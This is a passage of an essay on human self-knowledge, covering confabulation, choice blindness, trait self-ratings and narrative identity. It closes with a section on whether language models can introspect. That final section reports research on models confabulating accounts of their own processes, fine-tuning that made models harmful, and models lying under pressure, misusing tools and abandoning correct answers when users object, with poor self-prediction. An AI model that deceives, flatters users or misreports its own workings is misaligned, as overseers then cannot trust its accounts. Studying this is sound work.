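Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several other limitations. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Participants always explained themselves afterwards, if only seconds or minutes later. Nisbett and Wilson had not tried interrupting people while they were deciding, or telling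 them in advance to pay attention to how they decided. They expected longer delays to make reports less accurate, because people would forget what had influenced them and fall back on stereotyped explanations.

### Split-brain patients

Some of the most striking explanations people give for their own actions come from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, known as P.S., by showing a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controls speech in most people, and a snowy scene to the right half. P.S. then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken,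 and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

This is confabulation in one identifiable person. The experimenters knew why his left hand had chosen the shovel, and the half of his brain that produced his explanation had never seen the snow. The case also shows that someone can invent a reason without hesitating and apparently without noticing.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that researchers went on to extrapolate from split-brain patients like P.S. to people in general. That is a large step, because P.S. could not have given the right answer. Surgery had disconnected the speaking half of his brain from the information it needed. Most people have not had this surgery. They may well share his tendency to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible stories, but his case does not show how often they have such gaps.

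### Choice blindness

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect confabulation in individual people who have not had brain surgery. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On some trials, he then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give people the face they had not chosen.

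People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Johansson and colleagues also counted what people said in interviews afterwards, which brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. Making the two faces less alike did not help people notice. Those who missed a swap usually explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

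Some of the explanations were clearly confabulated because they mentioned something that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Other people, holding a photograph of a solemn face, said they had picked the woman because she was smiling, so they were still giving a reason for their original choice. Many explanations were too vague to assign to either face.

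Johansson and colleagues suggest that if people explain choices they never made as fluently as choices they did make, their explanations of real choices may also be suspect. This is a fair reason to distrust fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. But it does not show that most explanations are confabulated, because a true explanation and an invented one can sound alike even though they have different origins.

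Later experiments found the same effect, though its size varied widely. When people sampled flavours and smells, they noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed about 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones.

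A more serious doubt is whether people who say nothing really failed to notice the swaps. In a study of 32 people in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 17 per cent of swaps at once, close to the original result. When the researchers also counted people who mentioned a problem when asked afterwards, 75 per cent of participants had noticed at least one swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports detection rates among 87 adolescents of about 10 per cent at once and 55 to 58 per cent afterwards.

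In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked directly for these silent detections. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved. They correctly identified 84 per cent, including about five in six of those they had not reported at first, with few false alarms.

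People may have worked out only at that point which pictures must have been swapped. But 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changed pictures when the researchers asked if they had noticed anything special, before learning what the experiment was about. Their pupils had also widened when a wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing, which tends to happen when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

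People who knowingly explain a choice they did not make are not confabulating. Grassi and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. But their participants had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking and faced eight swaps instead of three, and a wrong picture on a screen is easy to put down to a computer error. Someone handed a photograph has much less reason to suspect anything. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews confirmed his participants had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on. Some ordinary people seem to confabulate reasons for choices they never made, but probably fewer than the original figures suggest.

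### Working out what someone cares about

None of these experiments measured how much a consideration such as softness or price mattered to a particular person. To do that, researchers need to see how one person makes many choices. Suppose Nina is choosing a flat and cares about size, quiet and the kitchen. Each flat gets a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute. If she weighs them all up, the value of a flat to her is:

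value = (size weight × size) + (quiet weight × quiet) + (kitchen weight × kitchen)

Only the relative weights matter here, so her weight for size can be set at 1. Nina then makes four choices, each between a larger flat and one that is quieter or has a better kitchen. The flats in each pair are otherwise equal.

| The larger flat leads on size by | The other flat leads by | Nina picks | Her weights must satisfy |
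|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 on kitchen | the better kitchen | kitchen above 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 on kitchen | the larger flat | kitchen below 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 on quiet | the quieter flat | quiet above 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 on quiet | the larger flat | quiet below 0.9 |

Taking the middle of each range, her weights are 1 for size, 0.8 for quiet and 0.4 for the kitchen.

Her choices also rule out three simple methods of deciding. If she had cared only about size, she would have taken the larger flat every time. If she had counted the attributes on which each flat was better, ignoring by how much, she would have treated the first two choices alike. And if she had given equal weight to everything she cared about, she would have picked the better kitchen twice or not at all.

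Nina now rates how much each attribute mattered to her: 0.8 for size, 0.6 for quiet and 0.5 for the kitchen. Her ratings are not exactly right, but they are in the right order and have a correlation of 0.93 with the weights from her choices. A stranger who has seen the same choices guesses 0.9 for size, 0.5 for quiet and 0.7 for the kitchen, and the correlation is only 0.33. Nina seems to know something about her motives that the stranger could not learn from watching her. If the stranger's guesses had also had a correlation of 0.93, Nina's report would be just as accurate, but it would not be evidence of privileged access.

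Three attributes and four choices are far too few for a real study, and real people are less consistent than Nina. Researchers therefore collect many more choices and use a computer to find the weights that best fit all of them.

### A better result for self-knowledge

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method in five studies with 1,144 people in total. In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films and later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The experimenters told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report on it.

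Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done. The shortcuts were the ones Nina's choices rule out: relying on a single attribute, weighting every attribute one cares about equally, and considering only which option is better on each attribute. Morris and colleagues then fitted models to each person's choices to estimate their weights and find out which shortcuts, if any, they had used. They checked the procedure on simulated decision-makers whose weights and methods they knew.

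The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported their whole combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes seem to have relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. They may have decided at the start to always take the largest home, for example, and then remembered that decision. But without these people, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Accuracy also remained high when the researchers left out the attributes that participants said they had ignored.

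For the last two of the five studies, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and paired each one with a person from the home or film studies. The observer saw all of that person's choices and tried to say how the person had made them. This comparison was more demanding than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had only a summary of the situation. The observers in Morris and colleagues' studies also earned a bonus for accuracy, unlike the original participants.

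The people who had made the choices still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. They were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to report the correct method. So observers could work out a good deal from the choices alone, especially about homes, but not everything that people knew about themselves.

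People's advantage over observers may not come from introspection. Someone who has always hated small homes could use that knowledge to explain her choices, and so could an old friend. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers were no more accurate about people demographically similar to themselves. But sharing someone's age or background is a poor substitute for knowing them, so a husband or wife would be a better observer for testing this explanation.

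It is even harder to tell which kind of introspection might be involved. If participants identify their motives more accurately than observers do, that is evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show that they perceive their motives directly. A participant who remembers muttering "too much traffic" to herself has evidence that the observer lacks, and Carruthers would expect her to use it to interpret her choices.

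Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts predicted almost exactly how many people would report their method correctly.

One reason for this pessimism may be that earlier researchers had used cruder methods to study the same question. According to Morris and colleagues, those researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, when only about 40 per cent of Morris and colleagues' own participants did. Even so, Nisbett and Wilson admitted that almost all the older studies had found *some* match between what people said they weighed and what they actually weighed. They attributed this match to training, since most of the participants were clinical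 psychologists or stockbrokers, who could recite the rules of their profession. People aren't trained to choose between imaginary homes with nine attributes, so training is a much less plausible explanation for the recent results.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worry that making people choose a hundred times tires them and pushes them towards simple rules they would not normally use. In their version, participants made only 14 choices, each between three houses with six attributes, and a statistical model estimated each person's weights. Estimating weights individually also avoids a problem with group averages, which can make people look more accurate than they are because one person's overestimate cancels out another's underestimate. In one of their studies, people who knew their own weights better were also happier with their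 choices.

Accuracy differed greatly between individuals in Morris and colleagues' studies, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, though some of this variation is probably measurement error because each person's correlation came from only nine attributes. Neither reasoning ability nor experience reliably predicted who would be accurate. People's ratings of their own insight didn't either, so feeling that one understands one's own choices does not seem to be a good sign of accuracy.

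### Generosity and self-image

People may be less willing to admit that they kept money they could have given away than that they chose a flat for its kitchen. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett had 71 people choose between earning money for themselves and for a charity, and asked how strongly they had wanted each. The preprint *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* reports five experiments, with 2,191 participants in total, that compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Only some of the choices involved helping others.

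People's reports matched their choices closely and were more accurate than observers' inferences. The researchers also shifted people's social preferences during the experiment, and the reports changed to match. Someone who was only repeating a settled belief about her own generosity would probably have kept giving the same report.

The one systematic distortion was that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. For example, a man who believes he should be generous but keeps most of the money describes his own generosity less reliably than a man who keeps it and sees nothing wrong with that. It isn't clear whether the first man is deceiving himself or only the experimenter. If he knows he wanted the money, he has a reason to lie about it but doesn't lack self-knowledge.

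### Motives that remain hard to know

The pessimistic and optimistic results are more compatible than they look, because they mostly concern different things. Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people had in front of them in a table while they were choosing, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to think about, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Position is a cause of the shopper's choice but hardly a motive, since her reason for wanting the pair was not that it was on the right. A person can therefore know her motives without knowing everything that influenced her choice.

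Some hidden influences are closer to motives. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had affected them, and participants persistently denied it. Perhaps some had assumed, without noticing, that somebody else would help. Others may have noticed but been ashamed to say so.

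Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly bad at recognising the influence of things that did not happen. Someone may dislike a new neighbour because he never says hello, but blame something he once said. They expected people to have the same difficulty with tone of voice and posture, which people have few words for, and with small causes that have large effects. For example, an insomniac is more likely to blame stress than an overheated bedroom.

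Real decisions also rarely come with a table of attributes, and people often explain them months later. Small and Cook, in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, list five problems for researchers who interview people about their motives. People may lie or misremember. They may also make what they did sound more reasonable or more deliberate than it was, or give one motive when they had several. The man in the meeting could have done the last three without lying. He did think the plan was too expensive, and that may even have been part of why he interrupted.

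His irritation meets several of the conditions under which people seem to know their motives least. He was not attending to it, it does not fit his idea of himself as a fair colleague, and he has a respectable reason to cite instead. The experiment with the cold teacher suggests that dislike can bias people's judgment without their noticing. So the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found for flats and films is weak evidence that he would recognise his spite.

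## Forming a view of one's character and situation

Suppose the man from the meeting realises that he interrupted his colleague out of irritation. He still doesn't know whether he is an irritable person. He cannot find out by attending to how he feels now, because irritability is a tendency that shows over months and in different company. He has to remember other meetings and infer a pattern from them, and he may have to ask the people who were there.

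Cassam (2014), in *Self-knowledge for humans*, uses the term *substantial* self-knowledge for knowledge of things such as one's character, values, emotions and abilities. He contrasts it with trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, and other people can challenge it. Cassam complains that philosophers who write about self-knowledge usually mention the substantial kind only to set it aside, although it is what most people think self-knowledge is.

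### Inferring a trait

Some philosophers deny that there are any character traits to know about. Gilbert Harman bases this view on experiments like Stanley Milgram's, in which people were told to give stronger and stronger electric shocks to an unseen "victim". As Cassam recounts in the chapter *Knowing Yourself*, everyone continued to at least 300 volts, and 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450. Harman concludes that situations explain what people do, and that character adds nothing to the explanation.

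Cassam replies that character can explain some of what people do even if it doesn't explain how they behave in extreme circumstances. He imagines a man called Woody, who labels his files at work, folds his clothes carefully at bedtime and nags his teenage children about their bedrooms. Woody's fastidiousness explains all of this, while no single situation does.

On Cassam's account, Woody has to make two inferences to find out that he is fastidious. He feels dismay and irritation when he pictures the bedrooms or remembers leaving his desk untidy, and from such feelings he infers that he cares about order. He must then infer that he cares enough to count as fastidious, which requires the concept of fastidiousness. His friends would have to judge from what he says and does, whereas he relies mostly on thoughts and feelings that only he can observe.

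This seems to describe correctly what Woody cares about, but calling someone fastidious also compares him with other people. His children's rooms are tidy by normal teenage standards. His irritation is good evidence that he minds the state of the rooms, but not that most parents wouldn't mind it. Someone who has always lived by his own standards may assume they are ordinary, and his family could correct him.

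People may not need to remember particular events to judge their own traits. The patient K.C. could not recall any event from his own past. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him in the early 1990s to rate his own traits, his ratings broadly agreed with his mother's ratings of him. K.C. apparently had a summary of what he was like without remembering any of the events behind it.

### Comparing people with their friends

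To check Woody's opinion of himself, a researcher needs a measure of his character that doesn't depend on what he or his friends say. In *Who Knows What About a Person*, Vazire (2010) compared people's opinions of themselves, and other people's opinions of them, with their behaviour. The 165 participants rated their own traits, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each participant.

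According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the participants then took an IQ test and joined a group discussion without a leader, so that the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech, on camera and in front of stern experimenters, about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders later watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

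Vazire predicted that people would judge their own traits more accurately than others would when the traits are hard to observe, and less accurately when the traits are very desirable or undesirable. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), an essay she wrote for a general audience, summarises the results. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their friends judged their intelligence and creativity more accurately. There was no difference in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness.

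People were bad at judging their own intelligence because some overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. As a result, their self-ratings on traits like intelligence had almost no relationship to reality. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that friends and family often rated people more positively than people rated themselves, but still gave their highest ratings to those who really were the most intelligent.

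A speech to a stern experimenter is a small and unusual sample of a person's anxiety. An earlier study, Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), sampled everyday life instead. Vazire and Mehl asked 79 students to wear a small recorder for four days. It switched on at intervals and produced about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants listened and noted what each student was doing. The students had rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person, and close friends and relatives had rated them too.

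On average, the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with their recorded behaviour, and so did the ratings of the people close to them. A single friend did almost as well, at 0.23, so friends and relatives didn't match the students just because the researchers averaged several opinions. The averages conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Accuracy of the student's own rating | Accuracy of friends' and relatives' ratings |
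|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | -0.05 |
| Laughing | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | -0.06 | 0.25 |

Individual rows don't support strong conclusions, because only three of the 20 differences were statistically significant. The students were better at saying how much they argued, and the others were better at saying how much the students attended class and talked one-on-one. The researchers heard arguments in only about 0.2 per cent of recordings. Vazire's later distinction between hidden and visible traits doesn't obviously explain why students were so poor at saying how much they went to class.

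Four days is a short time in which to see how someone usually behaves, so a correlation of 0.26 is not as low as it may seem. It is some evidence against Harman, since ratings of how people typically behave could not have predicted what they did that week unless people had fairly stable tendencies. Vazire and Mehl also found that adding friends' and relatives' ratings to the students' own improved the predictions for seven of the 20 behaviours, and that adding the students' ratings to the others' also improved seven.

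Vazire and Mehl describe a study of patients with heart failure in which spouses' ratings of how well the patients could cope helped predict who would survive the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combines many earlier studies in three meta-analyses, and psychologists now often cite it as evidence that other people's impressions contain information that self-ratings lack.

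### Later tests

Later studies support the general idea that people and their friends know different things, but not every detail of Vazire's model. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people over two days. They found modest evidence that the participants and people who knew them judged most of the main personality traits with some accuracy. Strangers did so only for extraversion.

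Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils, aged about 14 or 18, on six abilities. The pupils also rated their own abilities, and two randomly chosen classmates rated each pupil. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge verbal intelligence with any accuracy, as Vazire's model would suggest. But pupils of both ages judged their own creativity fairly well, which the model would not suggest. This may be because they rated each ability just after taking the test for it and remembered how the test went.

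The evidence about social skills is contradictory. The pupils in both age groups had some idea of how well they handled other people's emotions. But in *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, Heck, Brown and Chabris found that people who claimed more social skill did worse on tests of social intelligence, and they found this again in a preregistered replication. The two teams used different tests, and the pupils' test was not very reliable, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

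Many studies measure only whether people's ratings of themselves agree with other people's ratings of them, not how they behave. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected ratings of 921 people from others who knew them. These ratings correlated with people's own at between 0.63 and 0.72 for four of the five broad traits that personality psychologists most often use, and at 0.42 for the fifth, openness. The usual range is lower, about 0.30 to 0.55 according to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*. Agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a woman's friends may think she is anxious only because she has told them so.

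A person's acquaintances can also agree that he has a trait that he neither claims to have nor expects others to see in him. Gallrein, Weßels and colleagues (2016), in *I still cannot see it*, found such "blind spots" in Germany, as an earlier study had, and also in the United States. In one of their two studies, the raters included classmates who disliked the person as well as classmates who liked him. But the studies used the raters' shared opinion as the standard, and classmates can share a prejudice.

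People could ask their friends, who may know some things about them better than they do, but they don't readily believe the answers. Vazire reports in her essay that small amounts of feedback had little effect on how people saw themselves. People have some idea of where others see them differently, so they may hear the feedback and disagree with it.

### The gambler's resolution

So far, a person's character has appeared as a fact that he discovers, sometimes less well than someone close to him does. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people also relate to themselves in a quite different way. Suppose someone asks a woman whether she will go to a party on Friday. She could predict what she will do from her habits, as a friend might, and answer that she usually stays at home when she is tired. Moran calls this the theoretical stance. Or she could consider whether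 the party is worth going to and make up her mind, which only she can do. Moran calls this the deliberative stance.

Moran illustrates the difference with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. When he comes near the gaming table, he relies on his resolution to stop him and finds that it can't. His decision is now only a fact about his past, and he has to make it again.

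The gambler could treat his resolution as evidence of what he will do. He could ask how strong it is and how long his earlier resolutions lasted, and he might well conclude that he is going to gamble. Moran thinks that if the gambler lets this prediction settle the matter, he evades the question of whether to gamble, which is his to answer. His reasons for stopping, such as his debts, are as good as they were yesterday, and whether he acts on them is up to him.

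A gambler who ignores his record may seem foolish, and Moran agrees that pretending the record doesn't exist would also be an evasion. The gambler can use it in deciding what to do, for instance by leaving his bank card with his sister. It is less clear what he should say if she asks whether he will stop. "Yes" expresses his decision, but she may be deciding whether to lend him money, and for that she needs to know how likely he is to stop. An honest answer would probably include both his decision and his record.

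### A finding or a commitment

The deliberative stance works less well for character than for decisions. Woody cannot find out whether he is fastidious by asking whether fastidiousness is good, and he cannot become relaxed just by concluding that it isn't.

People can be wrong even about their own values, although asking what one values seems close to asking what is valuable. Cassam borrows an example from Charles Taylor of an "instinctive racist", who feels moral solidarity only with members of his own race. If he asks himself whether race matters morally, he may sincerely answer that it doesn't, yet, as Taylor puts it, "he does not feel it". He could easily draw the wrong conclusion about his own values from this correct answer about race.

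Martha Nussbaum goes much further than Moran in the case of love. In Proust's novel, Marcel analyses his feelings and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and he is in anguish. Nussbaum thinks that his suffering constitutes his love rather than merely revealing it, and that he did not love her while he was denying it. Cassam finds this no more plausible than the idea that jealousy disappears when someone denies it. Anguish is evidence of love, but Marcel could misread it, since people also suffer when they lose someone they only depended on.

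People can still change some of their states by thinking about them. In another of Taylor's examples, a man feels remorse because he senses that he did something wrong. If he thinks it over and decides that he did nothing wrong, the remorse may fade. Cassam replies that the man's belief that he acted badly can both help to make his feeling one of remorse and be his evidence that he feels remorse.

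Something similar is true of traits, though they change more slowly than feelings. If the man from the meeting concludes that he is irritable, he is describing how he has behaved in the past. If he resolves to let people finish, and does so for years, he will no longer be irritable. He can go wrong by saying "that's just how I am", as if his past behaviour settled how he will act in the next meeting, or by calling himself patient because of a resolution he made this morning.

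### Life as a story

Some philosophers think that knowing a list of one's traits is not enough to understand oneself. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that a person makes herself who she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story. The person doesn't have to tell anyone the story or consciously think about most of it. For example, a woman who grew up poor might feel uneasy whenever she spends money, and understand her unease as part of a life that began in poverty.

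Schechtman places two limits on the stories people form about their own lives. A person must be able to explain parts of her story when asked, and the story must broadly fit the facts. The second limit rules out the story of a man living today who seems to remember commanding the French army at Waterloo.

On this view, a trait belongs to a person less fully if he cannot fit it into his own account of himself. That is hard to accept in the case of the man from the meeting. He describes himself as a fair-minded colleague and leaves out his pettiness, but the people he interrupts would not think it any less his. Schechtman may be right about which traits he *identifies* with, but that seems different from what he is like.

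Galen Strawson objects to the whole approach in *Against Narrativity* (2004). He denies both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone ought to. His main evidence against the first claim is his own experience. He remembers his past and knows that it happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that the self he is now was there. He calls people like this "Episodic", and people who feel that their present self reaches far into the past and future "Diachronic".

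Strawson anticipates the objection that he lives by a story without noticing it, since he keeps appointments and finishes books. He replies that if making coffee counts as living a narrative, because it requires doing things in the right order, then the claim that everyone lives by narratives is true but trivial.

Strawson could be wrong about his own experience, because people seem to be unreliable judges of the general structure of their experience. But the claim that *everyone* lives by a story has no better support, and people can plainly understand themselves without one. Woody needs to notice a pattern in his feelings, but he doesn't need to make it into a story. Strawson adds that each retelling tends to take a story further from the facts. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments make this worry more serious, since participants gave plausible but often wrong explanations of what they had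 done.

### One person among others

Forming a view of one's situation requires an idea of a world that contains more than oneself. For example, when a pillar hides the soloist from a woman at a concert, she assumes that he is still on stage, and that people across the aisle can see him and could see her if they turned round. Gareth Evans thought that anyone with an idea of an objective world must be able to think this way. What she perceives depends on both how things are and where she is, and she has to be able to distinguish the two. Lewis's two gods knew everything about their world except which of them they were. A creature with the opposite problem would know only how things looked from where it was, and have no idea that there were other places to look from.

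According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Kant have asked what else a person must be able to think if she is to be self-conscious at all. Fichte and Hegel both held that she must be aware of other subjects. The best-known modern argument for a view like this comes from P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, in *Individuals* (1959). It goes roughly like this:

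1. When a woman thinks "I am in pain", she applies a general concept, being in pain, to a particular subject.
2. Someone who has a general concept must be able to make sense of applying it to different individuals.
3. So she can ascribe pain to herself only if she could also ascribe it to others.
4. She could ascribe it to others only if she could pick them out and tell them apart.
5. She could not do this if she thought of them purely as minds, because she would have no way of telling one mind from another. She must be able to think of them as having bodies.
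6. So anyone who ascribes experiences to herself must have the concept of a person, a single thing that has both a body and experiences, and must think of herself as one person among possible others.

Wittgenstein's remarks about pain suggest a way to reject the first premise. If "I am in pain" is more like a groan than a report, the speaker isn't applying a concept to anyone. P. F. Strawson thought that philosophers who deny that experiences have owners cannot say which experiences they mean without calling them someone's. Even if the premise is true, it limits what the argument can prove, because a newborn who feels pain without ascribing it to herself does not need any idea of other people.

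The fourth premise may also be too strong. A woman could understand that "in pain" might be true of someone else without having any way to find out who, just as people can understand a claim about a distant galaxy without being able to check it. P. F. Strawson would answer that she learned a single concept with two uses. On his view, she applies it to herself without observing anything and to others by watching what they do, and someone who had mastered only the first use would not have the concept.

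He also claimed that behaviour gives "logically adequate" grounds for ascribing experiences to others, which would refute anyone who doubts that other minds exist. A. J. Ayer replied with an imaginary child brought up by machines that look like people. The child learns to ascribe pain to himself and to them, but he is right only about himself. Barry Stroud objected more generally in 1968 that an argument of this kind can show at most that people must *believe* in other minds, not that there are any. These objections succeed against the claim about behaviour, but they do not affect the six steps above, since Ayer's child does think of himself as one person among others.

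An eleventh-century thought experiment poses a harder problem for P. F. Strawson. Avicenna imagined a newly created man floating in a void with all his senses disabled, and argued that this man would still be aware of himself. P. F. Strawson allowed that a person might survive the loss of her body, but said that she would have to think of herself as a *former* person. Avicenna's man has no earlier life to look back on. Perhaps he would have the faint awareness of being a subject that Zahavi finds in all experience, which involves no concepts and so falls outside the argument. But he could not wonder where he was or who else was there, because he would have no idea that places exist.

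## Testing self-knowledge in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily describe their own thoughts and motives. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini replied that it had jotted down words, pictured elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, although it has no way of reading anything aloud.

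A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from people describing their own minds. It can therefore produce a convincing account of writing a poem whether or not anything similar happened inside it. When a woman says she pictured an elephant, the obvious explanation is that she did, but the same statement from a model is at least as likely to be just an imitation of what a person would say.

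Researchers avoid this problem by asking about facts they can check. They install a tendency or an internal state in a model, or measure how it behaves, and then see whether its reports match. A model is in some ways easier to study than the man from the meeting, because researchers can retrain it, alter its internal state halfway through an answer, or ask it the same question a thousand times.

### Tendencies that training installed

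Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a trained model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks, without describing the models as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could then report their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although the conversation contained no hints of them.

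Plunkett and colleagues tested more precise reports, using a method like the one Morris and colleagues used to measure how much people care about the features of a flat. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as "Macbeth", who chose between flats, and "Thor", who chose between refrigerators. For each chooser they drew five random weights between -100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and worked out which options those weights favoured. They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 50 choices per chooser but never showed them the weights. The weights that best fitted the models' later choices correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked.

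Next they asked the models to imagine being a character such as Macbeth and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the reports matched the weights in the fine-tuned models' choices.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
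| Model also trained on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correct reports in the last row described half of the choosers, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting weights that nobody had installed. For 100 new choosers, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Common sense cannot explain these results, because the random weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not work out their weights by observing their own choices, since they never chose and reported in the same conversation. Training them to choose in a certain way must therefore have affected their reports of those choices.

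Correct reports don't establish that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues admit that fine-tuning may have disposed the models to give the right reports as a side effect. Similarly, someone raised to be thrifty may also have picked up the habit of calling himself thrifty, without ever checking how he spends his money. It is also unclear whether a report about choosing as Macbeth expresses a first-person thought, even if it accurately describes the model's workings.

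Later studies of trained-in tendencies disagree. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training made them safer. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code. Such reports could help developers notice that something has gone wrong, but a model that has learned to talk in a harmful way might also call itself harmful without any self-knowledge.

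*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes the opposite result. Fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, but its score for stating these constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model kept some access to what it had learned, because its reports were still a better predictor of which ingredients it would avoid than a direct reading of its internal state was.

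### Tendencies that nobody installed

Developers would most like to know about tendencies they did not intend to create. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed behaviors such as lying under pressure, misusing tools, or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They used nine sets of tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations, such as how often it would give in on history questions and on physics questions.

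| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

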